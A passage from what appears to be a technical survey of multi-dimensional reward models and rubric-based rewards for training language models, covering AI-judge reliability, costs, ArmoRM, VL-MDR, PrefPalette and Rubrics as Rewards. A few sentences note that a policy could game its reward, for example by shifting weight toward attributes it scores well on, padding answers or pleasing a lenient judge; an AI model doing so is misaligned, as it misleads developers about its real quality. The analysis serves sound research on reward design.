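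Coarse scales also lose information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters consistently preferred one answer over the other in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A single yes/no verdict would hide even more of these differences, so a rubric needs several criteria to separate good answers from excellent ones.

### Whether AI judges keep criteria apart

A language model can score thousands of answers without fatigue, but its scores for different qualities may all reflect the same overall impression. Hu and colleagues first noticed this in GPT-3.5's ratings of summaries. Its scores for four qualities correlated with one another much more strongly than human experts' scores did. The model and the experts rated the same summaries, so real differences in quality can't explain the gap.

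They then damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at one quality, and measured how far GPT-3.5's score for each quality fell. One edit changed facts in a summary but left its grammar intact. The score for avoiding contradictions fell by 3.68 points, as it should have, but the grammar score also fell by 2.78. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 points and the coherence score by 1.16. Putting the sentences in the wrong order, which should damage coherence, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15.

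GPT-4 detected the intended damage more often, but its ratings were also more affected by irrelevant damage. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Asking it to list the relevant faults first, or to check its evaluation afterwards, didn't reliably solve the problem. The pattern persisted even when the researchers left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judges applied a default standard of quality that the wording of a criterion only partly changed.

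Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found a similar problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four AI judges compared models' answers with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences between models, because a stronger model is often both more correct and more complete, but the close link between style and correctness is harder to explain.

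They also tested how well the five scores predicted the judge's overall verdict. The scores left 26% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with step-by-step reasoning off. Turning reasoning on reduced DeepSeek's figure to 71%. A developer can avoid this problem by ignoring the overall verdict and combining the criterion scores with a fixed formula, but that would not make the scores more distinct.

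The obvious remedy is to score each criterion in a separate request to the judge model. Rao and Callison-Burch, citing earlier research, make this the default in *Autorubric*, their open-source software for rubric-based judging. The evidence that it works is mixed. When Feuer and colleagues scored criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed the same. In Hu and colleagues' tests, changing facts lowered the judge's grammar score even though the judge scored one quality at a time. Separate requests stop a judge from copying its score for one criterion to the next, but the judge still sees the whole answer each time, and the general impression comes from that answer.

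Newer judges may do better. Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test deliberately includes conflicts, such as natural but factually wrong answers, so that a judge relying on overall quality would do badly. Gemini 3 Flash, with a separate call for each criterion, still reached the moderate-to-good kappas reported above. But a language model wrote the answers and the reference labels, so the conflicts may be more obvious than those in real conversations.

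In a related comparison, the choice of judge mattered more than how the researchers used it. Average kappa was 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.46 for GPT-5.4-nano and about zero for the small LLaMA-3.1-8B. Polling the same judge three or five times improved Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's. The researchers ran each set-up once, so small differences may be due to chance.

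### How consistent AI judges are

AI judges can be more consistent than people and still repeat the same errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared judges under matched conditions and found that AI judges were more self-consistent than human experts, and far more so than crowd workers. But judges from different model families disagreed with each other roughly twice as much as judges from the same family, so using five versions of one company's model gives much less information than using five independent judges.

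Some verdicts also change when the same judge rates the same material again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured an average flip rate of 13.6% at temperature 1, a setting that allows considerable randomness in a model's output. If verdicts on individual criteria flipped at that rate, about two out of 15 would change on a second run. The least stable 28% of questions needed at least 15 repeated judgements to reach 90% reliability.

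Changing the judge can also change how strict the scores are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found that prompt design rarely affected how accurately they judged whether answers were right. But detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. A steerable model's "warmth 3" may therefore mean something different under a new judge, so a developer who changes judges would have to check again what each point on a control means.

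### What it costs to judge 15 criteria

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to one prompt during training, and a judge scores each answer on 15 criteria. The judge can score all 15 criteria in one call per answer, which takes 8 calls, or score each criterion separately, which takes 120.

The separate calls cost less than 15 times as much, because the judge writes the same number of verdicts either way. It does read more text, since each call includes the prompt and the answer again. Providers charge by the *token*, a word fragment, and charge less for text that the model has recently processed and stored in a cache. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives one set of prices per million tokens: $3 for input, $15 for output, $3.75 to write to the cache and $0.30 to read from it.

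The table uses these prices and assumes 1,000 tokens for the instructions, prompt and answer together, 40 for each criterion, and 60 for each verdict with a short explanation:

| Set-up | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 8 | 12,800 | 7,200 | $0.15 |
| Separate calls | 120 | 124,800 | 7,200 | $0.48 |
| Separate calls with caching | 120 | 124,800 | 7,200 | $0.19 |

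Judging the answers to 10,000 prompts costs about $1,500 with one call per answer and $4,800 with a separate call for each criterion, or $1,900 if the separate calls use caching. Caching saves this much only if the first call about an answer finishes before the other 14 begin. Reasoning can cost more than everything else combined. If the judge wrote 500 tokens of reasoning in every call, that would add $0.06 per prompt with one call per answer (8 calls) and $0.90 with separate calls (120 calls), although a judge considering all 15 criteria in one call would probably reason for longer.

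Adding criteria to a single call costs little. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics*, which scores changes to software, the cost of a judgement correlated more strongly with the length of the code change (rank correlation 0.68) than with the number of criteria (0.43). For code changes of similar length, using a rubric with twelve or more criteria instead of a shorter one added less than 0.2 cents per judgement.

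Using a cheaper judge can save more money than combining calls. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging with Gemini 3 Flash in a small training run of 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt. Judging an answer on about seven criteria therefore cost roughly a tenth of a cent, compared with nearly two cents in the one-call example above.

Paying people to give these verdicts during training would be too expensive. At ten seconds per verdict, the 120 verdicts for one prompt would take 20 minutes, and 10,000 prompts would take more than 3,300 hours. Human ratings make more sense for training the reward model or for checking a sample of the judge's verdicts.

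### What experts cost when they write the criteria

Prompt-specific rubrics need new criteria for every prompt, and in specialist fields somebody with the right training has to write or check them.

HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI systems on medical conversations, shows that results from a very large set of specific criteria can be reported on a handful of general dimensions. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries and that the benchmark groups its evaluation under five axes.

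In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics for AI-written medical notes. At $100 an hour, each rubric would cost about $29.50. The clinicians found patients' emotions among the hardest things to turn into criteria, so precise rules for warmth or tact may also be hard to write.

Legal work cost more, at about $177 per task for *LexRubric* (2026). Three experts worked in turn on each of its 872 legal tasks, and each earned between $44.10 and $73.50 per task. The total of about $154,000 also paid for a reference answer to each task. Rubrics for 5,000 conversations, the size of HealthBench, would cost about $150,000 at the clinical rate and $880,000 at the legal rate.

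Language models can write criteria for far less. The clinical project paid about $0.02 for each rubric from OpenAI's o3 model, and reports that the cheaper rubrics did not reduce agreement on system rankings in its later experiments. Rubrics for code changes in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics* cost more because a model first had to explore the software project. Their median cost was $1.16 without caching and about a quarter of that with it.

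These prices leave out the time people spend checking the results. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, two language models drafted the rubrics, but six experts needed about 150 hours to correct them in two rounds of review. A fixed list of dimensions avoids repeating that work for every prompt, although raters or judges must still label enough answers on each dimension.

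## A long fixed list from which each prompt uses a few

Most dimensions in a long fixed list are irrelevant to any one prompt, so designers usually add a gate that selects or weights the ones that matter.

### FLASK and ArmoRM

An early version of this idea came from evaluation rather than training. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defined 12 skills for judging chatbots, including logical correctness, factuality, conciseness and harmlessness. GPT-4 read each of 1,740 test instructions, along with a reference answer and the 12 definitions, and picked the three skills the instruction most required. People or AI judges then scored answers from 1 to 5 on those three skills only.

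The researchers limited GPT-4 to three skills per instruction because, without a limit, it tagged most instructions with skills such as readability and comprehension, which help almost any answer. The order of the list also influenced its picks, so they shuffled the list each time.

Ten people checked the skills GPT-4 picked for a sample of 200 instructions and accepted 95.22% of those skills. This figure doesn't count skills that GPT-4 should have picked but didn't.

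GPT-4's ratings were slightly closer to people's when it scored the selected skills than when it gave a single overall score (rank correlation 0.68, compared with 0.64). However, a suitable dimension can still be hard to rate. Agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.73 for logical correctness but only 0.09 for readability.

A year later, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a gate into a reward model called ArmoRM. They took 19 dimensions from eight existing datasets, including the five from HelpSteer and five that apply only to code. Each answer had ratings only for its own dataset's dimensions, and training ignored the missing ratings. Some dimensions are nearly duplicates, such as the helpfulness scores from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The researchers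 kept both because people rated the HelpSteer answers and GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback ones, under different guidelines.

ArmoRM's gate is a small network that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. It outputs 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The researchers wanted safety to count heavily on prompts that could easily draw an unsafe answer and very little on mathematics problems, which fixed weights can't do. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

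R = Σ g_k(x) × (r_k − λ_k r_verbosity)

where g_k(x) is the gate's weight for dimension k and r_k is the answer's score on it. The subtraction is there because most of the scores rose with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative would have passed that bias on. The researchers chose each λ_k so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Since λ_k is the same for every prompt, the correction doesn't allow for prompts that need a long answer.

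ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. Reasoning rose from 86.4 to 97.3 and hard chat from 65.1 to 76.8, but ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no results for a version with fixed weights, so the improvement could come from the gate, the 19 sets of ratings or the extra comparisons they used to train the gate.

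Later developers have adapted the design to specialist fields. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a reward model for Turkish law with five dimensions and a gate that can give more weight to statutory accuracy on regulatory questions and to case citations on questions about precedent.

Developers can also set the weights by hand. *CONCUR* (2026) trains one policy on several tasks, including mathematics, code and writing, and sets each task's reward components and weights in advance. (The paper uses "gate" differently, to mean tying an extra reward, such as one for length, to the task's main score.) Anyone can read and change such a rule, but applying it requires knowing which task each prompt belongs to.

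### How VL-MDR scores an answer

ArmoRM's weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so all 19 dimensions have some effect on every prompt. VL-MDR, the image-question reward model by Chen and colleagues, drops all but three of its 21 dimensions. It works in five steps:

1. A language model that can process images reads the image, the question and the answer. The system takes its internal state at the end of the question, h_q, and at the end of the answer, h_r. The model processes text from left to right, so h_q contains no information about the answer.
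2. A small network turns h_q into a relevance probability for each dimension. The mask m_k is 1 for the three most relevant dimensions and 0 for the other 18.
3. A second network turns h_r into a score s_k on every dimension, including the irrelevant ones.
4. A third network turns h_q into an importance value u_k for each dimension. The weights are α_k = m_k e^(u_k) / Σ_j m_j e^(u_j), so the three active weights add up to 1 and the rest are zero.
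5. The reward is R = Σ α_k σ(s_k), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

The table applies these steps to two versions of the bereavement message. One is a stiff form letter with the right facts, and the other is kind but gives the wrong day for the father's death. The numbers are invented, and so is the list of dimensions, because VL-MDR's own dimensions concern images.

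| Dimension | Relevance | Importance u | Weight α | Stiff letter | Kind letter, wrong day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Tact | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Brevity | 0.71 | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correctness | 0.64 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Execution speed | 0.01 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The stiff letter scores 0.48 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.90, or 0.46, and the kind letter scores 0.79. The wrong day doesn't lower the kind letter's score, because correctness came fourth in relevance and only three dimensions are active. With four active dimensions, correctness would have the same weight as warmth, and the stiff letter would score 0.62 to the kind letter's 0.57. A cutoff can therefore discard a dimension that the importance network would weight as heavily as any other.

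Every answer to a prompt has the same weights, because the gate never sees the answers.

The scoring network learns from comparisons. For each tagged dimension, training pushes the better answer's score at least 0.3 above the other's, or pulls the two scores together if the judges called a tie. Scores learned from comparisons would need further calibration before a slider could use them. ArmoRM, by contrast, learns its 19 scores from ratings.

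The three networks add only 0.25% to the size of the underlying model, and scoring a whole benchmark with them took about as long as with a single-score model.

### How much the gate contributed

Chen and colleagues trained five variants on the same 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench, a set of comparisons between answers to questions about images. Overall accuracy counts every comparison equally, and macro accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the benchmark's three categories.

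| Variant | Gate | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | no | 64.55% | 60.87% |
| 7 dimensions | yes | 67.12% | 64.20% |
| 21 dimensions, no labels for which answer won on each | yes | 68.72% | 65.94% |
| 21 dimensions | no | 69.77% | 68.51% |
| 21 dimensions | yes | 70.81% | 69.96% |

The full design beat the single score by 6.26 points. A variant with 21 outputs and a gate, but no labels for which answer was better on each dimension, achieved two-thirds of that gain. Adding those labels raised the result by another 2.09 points. Replacing seven broad dimensions with 21 narrow ones, while keeping a gate, raised it by 3.69 points.

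The gate itself added only 1.04 points. The published percentages fit a test of 1,247 comparisons, so this was a net gain of 13 comparisons. That gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the gated and ungated models differed on fewer than about 44 comparisons. Two separately trained models probably differ on more than that. Going from one score to 21 dimensions gained 78 comparisons, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

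Accuracy peaked with three active dimensions and fell as more were added. Three may not be the right number in general, because the judges had tagged exactly three dimensions per question. Each dimension's scorer therefore learned only from questions where that dimension was in the top three, and a fourth active dimension adds a scorer that had no training on questions of that kind. If the judges had tagged five dimensions per question, accuracy might have peaked at five.

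The filtering required the three AI judges to agree on which dimensions were relevant and on the overall winner, but not on the winner for each dimension. A correct overall verdict is weak evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that 20% to 30% of AI judges' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques.

Before filtering, all three dimension verdicts matched the overall verdict in 64.3% of pairs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable labels, but it could also be a halo effect.

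VL-MDR's advantage over good single-score models is also smaller than the ablation suggests. After training on the full dataset, it reached 73.06% overall, while Skywork-VL-Reward, a single-score model of the same size, reached 72.98%, a difference of one comparison. VL-MDR was more even across categories, with a macro accuracy of 71.8% compared with 68.8%.

Chen and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best and worst of six answers to each prompt, then trained a policy on those pairs. The policies trained on VL-MDR's and Skywork's picks differed by at most 0.3 points on any of four benchmarks. The gated list therefore had almost no advantage over a strong single score for raising average quality. A developer who wants to steer the model might still prefer the gated list because it provides separate scores.

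### Rare dimensions have few labels

The 321,000 pairs have about 964,000 tags, or 46,000 per dimension on average, but the tags are spread very unevenly. The last column below shows the average number of pairs tagged with each dimension in a training batch, which is the 64 pairs the model processes before each update.

| Dimension | Share of tags | Approximate tags | Pairs per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
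| Object location | 16.7% | 161,000 | 32 |
| Common reasoning | 13.3% | 128,000 | 26 |
| Bias and fairness | 3.1% | 30,000 | 6 |
| Geometry | 0.4% | 3,900 | 0.8 |
| Code and sequence reasoning | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.2 |

Half of every batch directly trains the scorer for object location, while the scorer for code gets about one pair every five batches. Each dimension has 512 weights of its own in the last layer of the scoring network. That works out to more than 300 labeled pairs per weight for object location and about two for code.

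The earlier layers are shared, so the code scorer can use features learned from other dimensions. This helps, but it probably also makes the code score resemble a general quality score, because a thousand pairs are too few to separate the two well. The "code" dimension would then mostly repeat the others.

Checking for this is also difficult. If the team held back a tenth of the code pairs for testing, it would have about 100 test pairs. A scorer that got 70 of them right could have a true accuracy from about 61% to 79%.

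The gate has a similar problem. Only about one pair in 330 has the code tag, so a gate that never selects code is right about that tag 99.7% of the time and incurs very little training loss. Common dimensions also tend to occur together. Roughly three-quarters of the pairs tagged with object location were also tagged with a single object's attributes, which left one slot for all the other dimensions.

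VL-MDR's results on a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, only partly fit this account. It got 45.2% of code comparisons right, worse than guessing, but other reward models of its size also did badly on code. Mathematics had only about 2% of the tags, yet VL-MDR's score of 78.2% was the highest in the comparison. Safety dimensions had 9.9% of the tags, but VL-MDR scored 51.2% on safety, while a competing model reached 92.9%. Evidently the number of tags is not all that matters, and other factors include how closely the training pairs resemble the test.

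Merging rare dimensions into broader ones gives each more labels, but the seven-dimension variant was less accurate overall. A team can instead collect data specifically for the rare dimensions. ArmoRM's code dimensions came from a dataset of 50,000 answers about code, and even its least-covered dimension had about 13,000 ratings.

### Weights that change with the community

Another way to get enough labels is to generate them. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to rewrite Reddit comments at different levels of one attribute, such as formality, while changing the content and other attributes as little as possible. The instructions determine which version is more formal, so nobody has to label the pairs. For each of 19 attributes, *PrefPalette* trained a small model on these pairs. Nine of the attributes concern style and manners, such as humor, verbosity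 and empathy, and ten are broad values, such as tradition and security.

Another model then learned to predict which of two comments had received more net votes, using attribute weights that vary by context. Verbosity had the most influence on r/AskHistorians, where people expect thorough answers. Directness and sarcasm had the most influence on r/RoastMe, where people volunteer to be insulted. The same comment can therefore get a different score in each subreddit.

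PrefPalette predicted 84.9% of votes correctly, averaged over 45 communities. A version without attributes scored 83.7%, and a simpler version that added attribute scores to the comment's text scored 84.0%. The nine style attributes alone reached 84.5%, so the other ten dimensions added 0.4 points. On r/humor, the nine did slightly better than all 19 (91.8% compared with 91.4%).

These weights are less useful as slider settings than they look because they don't specify target levels. A community that hated long comments could also give verbosity a high weight. The relationships are also weak. Verbosity's correlation with votes was only 0.12 on r/AskHistorians and −0.06 on r/HighQualityGifs.

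PrefPalette's weights depend on both the post and the comment, whereas VL-MDR's depend only on the question. Two replies to the same post can therefore be scored with different weights. A policy trained against such a reward might learn to write answers that shift weight towards the attributes it does well on.

Tastes may also change. PrefPalette was trained on posts from 2022, and its accuracy on posts from January 2023 was 69.3%. A model without attributes or posting times fell further, to 56.2%. A product that sets weights by community or context would need to re-estimate them regularly.

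Li and colleagues remove the attribute models after training to save computing time. During training, they switch these models off more and more often so that the main model learns to predict votes without them. The finished system has no attribute scores to show or adjust, so a steerable product would have to keep the attribute models running.

### What a gate cannot score

A gate can only divide weight among the dimensions on its list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences also depend on qualities outside the list of 19 attributes, such as factual correctness and technical accuracy. Accuracy surely matters on r/AskHistorians, so the high weight on verbosity there may partly reflect a preference for well-researched answers. A policy trained on that reward could learn to write longer answers without making them more accurate.

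The gates in ArmoRM and VL-MDR also can't signal that nothing on the list fits. Their weights always add up to 1, and VL-MDR always keeps three dimensions, so a prompt the designers never anticipated still gets an ordinary-looking reward. A general quality score on the list reduces this risk. ArmoRM has several, and its gate can give them more weight when the specific dimensions don't apply.

Suppose a team notices that its model's condolence letters often mention illnesses the user never brought up, and wants to add a dimension for invented personal details. With VL-MDR, the new dimension might belong in the top three for pairs that already have three tags, so the team would have to retag the whole dataset and retrain. ArmoRM is easier to extend because it fits each dimension separately on top of a frozen model. Adding a dimension leaves the existing 19 scores unchanged and requires only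 ratings for the new dimension and a retrained gate.

Either way, the new dimension needs thousands of labeled answers, so adding it makes sense only if many prompts share the quality it measures. "Returns the items in their original order" matters a great deal for the Python function, but few other prompts would provide examples for training its scorer.

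## Criteria written for a single prompt: how rubric rewards work

A general-purpose language model can check the Python function against the criterion "returns the items in their original order" without labeled examples of that quality. *Rubric rewards* use this ability by having a language model judge each answer against the prompt's own rubric and turning its verdicts into the reward.

### From criteria to a policy update

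Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions or about 20,000 science questions. Their process has four steps:

1. Before training, a stronger model receives a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric.
2. During training, the policy writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with the rubric, and the system converts its output into a reward from 0 to 1.
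4. A training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The instructions for step 1 ask for 7 to 20 items, each with one of four labels. *Essential* items are facts or safety checks that a valid answer needs. *Important* items cover key reasoning and completeness, *Optional* items cover helpful style or extra depth, and *Pitfall* items cover common mistakes. The average rubric had about 7.5 items, so the model writing the rubrics usually stopped near the minimum.

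For step 4, the researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, write the comparison as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

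where r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If every answer in the group passes a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. If every answer gets the same total, training on that prompt changes nothing. A rubric is therefore useful only if it separates the answers that the policy actually writes.

GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a reward of 0.8 on a medical question doesn't have to mean the same as 0.8 on a letter. This suits rubrics that have no criteria in common, but it also means a rubric score can't serve directly as a slider's scale.

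The judge makes mistakes even with precise criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on students' chemistry answers that people had graded against 27 yes/no criteria. The model agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% when given five graded examples. RoBERTa, an older language model that other researchers had trained on such graded answers, reached 86.8%.

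Some judges are too lenient and others too strict. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, had people check 100 verdicts on individual criteria. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 of them and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. The checkers could see the judges' verdicts, so the true error rates may be higher. A policy trained with a lenient judge is rewarded for things it hasn't done.

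A program can check some criteria without a judge's opinion. Yu and colleagues, who train on questions about images, use a language model only to find a value in the answer, such as a time or an option letter. A program then compares that value with the correct one, which they hide from the language model to prevent copying. A program could likewise count the words in a letter.

### Two ways to turn verdicts into a reward

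Gunjal and colleagues compare two aggregation rules. *Explicit aggregation* takes a yes/no verdict on each criterion and calculates a weighted average:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The weights are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

*Implicit aggregation* leaves the weighing to the judge:

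r = f(prompt, answer, whole rubric)

The judge reads all the criteria and their labels, then gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1.

The table below gives an invented six-item rubric for the bereavement message and verdicts on two invented replies. The formal reply consists only of a draft: "My father died on Sunday. I would like to take this week off and will contact you on [day]." The warm reply opens with condolences to the user. Its 110-word draft contains the same facts and request but adds that the father died "after a long illness", which the user never said.

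| Criterion | Label | Weight | Formal reply | Warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft says that the user's father died on Sunday | Essential | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| The draft asks for time off | Essential | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| The reply offers the user condolences | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| The draft says when the user will next be in touch, or leaves a blank for it | Important | 0.7 | yes | yes |
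| The draft has at most 80 words | Optional | 0.3 | yes | no |
| The draft contains no medical detail that the user did not give | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes | no |

The weights add up to 4.6. With explicit aggregation, the formal reply earns 3.9 / 4.6, or 0.85, and the warm reply earns 3.4 / 4.6, or 0.74.

With implicit aggregation, the rewards depend on how the judge weighs the faults. One judge might treat a false statement about the father's health as making the draft unusable, and rate the replies 7 and 4. Rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, these ratings give rewards of 0.67 and 0.33. Another judge might penalize the coldness more and rate the replies 5 and 8, which gives rewards of 0.44 and 0.78 and reverses their order.

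Explicit aggregation lets a developer see which criteria decided the result and change their weights. Raising the weight of the condolences from 0.7 to anything above 1.2 would put the warm reply ahead, even with the invented illness still in it, because a weighted sum lets success on one criterion offset failure on another. Yu and colleagues limit this by setting the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. An implicit judge can treat a serious error as decisive even if nobody gave it a high weight, but the developer then has no weight to adjust.

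Pitfalls need careful wording under either rule. A positive weight works if the item describes avoiding the mistake, as in the table, and Gunjal and colleagues say that theirs do. However, they instruct the model that writes the rubrics to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give them negative weights. One published rubric includes the pitfall of failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood chemistry too fast. If that item kept its wording but had a weight of 0.9, an answer would earn credit for leaving out the warning.

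Rao and Callison-Burch keep the mistake as the criterion and subtract its weight if the judge finds it. They divide by the positive weights alone and don't let the score fall below zero. The formal reply then gets 3.0 / 3.7, or 0.81, and the warm reply gets (3.4 − 0.9) / 3.7, or 0.68. GRPO would treat these rewards the same as 0.85 and 0.74, because one set is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, and comparing answers within the group cancels both changes. The methods differ only when an answer would otherwise score below zero.

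### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues compared their rubric-trained policies with policies trained on a judge's rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Explicit aggregation did somewhat worse, though both versions beat the untrained model. A fixed list of generic criteria also did worse than implicit aggregation.

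HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. Part of the 31% gain may therefore come from the model learning to satisfy this kind of judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of improved reasoning, because those questions have known correct answers.

A further experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

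| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as a judge that had one. Gunjal and colleagues call this rubric, the weakest, significantly better than the reference-based rating, but the difference is 0.3 points and they report no margin of error.

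Model-written rubrics also did as well as the physicians' rubrics, which cost far more to produce. This holds only when someone has already supplied a good reference answer.

The labels contributed little. In another set of runs, the policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the labels. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes an answer is likely to contain. Confusing wording could also explain the result.

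They also argue that rubrics help weaker judges most. When Qwen-7B was the judge during training, rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was 0.1 points with Qwen-14B, 0.8 with Qwen-32B and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The smallest judge did benefit most, but the gains for the other three don't follow a pattern by size.

### Where the criteria come from

The writer of a rubric can work from different information, and each source tends to produce its own kind of error:

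| Method | What the writer sees | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | the prompt | criteria that any decent answer meets, or facts the writer has wrong |
| Reference answer | the prompt and one good answer | marking down good answers that take another route |
| Preferred and rejected answers | the prompt, two answers and people's choice | inventing a good reason for a poor choice |
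| Stronger model and current policy | the prompt and an answer from each | treating the stronger model's habits as requirements |
| Repeated refinement | a first rubric and the answers that score best on it | turning accidental differences into criteria |
| Several writers | lists from several models | duplicates, and mistakes that all the models share |

Writing rubrics from the **instruction alone** is the cheapest method, and it works for any prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and policies trained on these rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench. Even rubrics from a model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. Giving one of the six, o3-mini, a reference answer raised its result from 32.4% to 35.9%. That 3.5-point gain is larger than the 2.9-point gap between the best and worst rubric writers, so a team with a limited budget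 would do better to pay for good reference answers than for a larger model to write the rubrics.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025) also uses this kind of reward. According to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), its method takes a weighted average of continuous scores instead of yes/no verdicts. Continuous scores can separate two answers that would both get a "yes", but the judge then has to place each answer on a scale.

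One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a calculated total of 780 units and recommends starting cautiously with about 150. The rubric lists "about 150" as essential, so an answer with a different but defensible dose would fail that item.

When the reference answer is short, most of the rubric comes from the model that writes it. For one chemistry question, the reference answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but the rubric has seven items. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers. The rubric repeats the misspelling and gives an explanation of the term a weight of 4 out of 5.

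**Preferred and rejected answers.** *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers in which the better one is already known. A model picks the qualities relevant to the prompt and assesses both answers on them, quoting the passages that support each assessment. It then writes a short rubric that explains the preference. A filter discards the rubric if a judge using it picks the wrong answer.

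The pairs came from OpenRubrics, a collection of 35,600 samples. Liu and colleagues say a model wrote its criteria in a single step. They trained a rubric writer on 3,000 of the new rubrics and tested it with an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge on three benchmarks. The judge averaged 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with the contrast-based ones.

However, the filter can't detect a bad preference. If raters picked an answer because it was long, a rubric that rewards thoroughness would also score that answer higher and pass the filter.

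The writer also sees both answers when it writes the rubric. For a request to summarize a company, one answer broke off partway through a sentence, and the rubric required a summary "without being cut off mid-sentence", which few people would think of from the prompt alone. Such a criterion separates those two answers very well, but it may not separate 16 new ones, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with their rubrics.

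**Stronger model and current policy.** *QUBRIC* compares a stronger model's answer with one from the policy before training. Its criteria are the prompt's explicit requirements and whatever the stronger model's answer contains that the policy's lacks. These criteria cover things the policy can't yet do reliably, which gives GRPO something to learn from. Without the comparison, the trained policy scored 71.1 instead of 76.5 on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. It had scored 71.0 before rubric training. However, the rubrics stay fixed, so they still target the policy's original weaknesses after it has overcome them.

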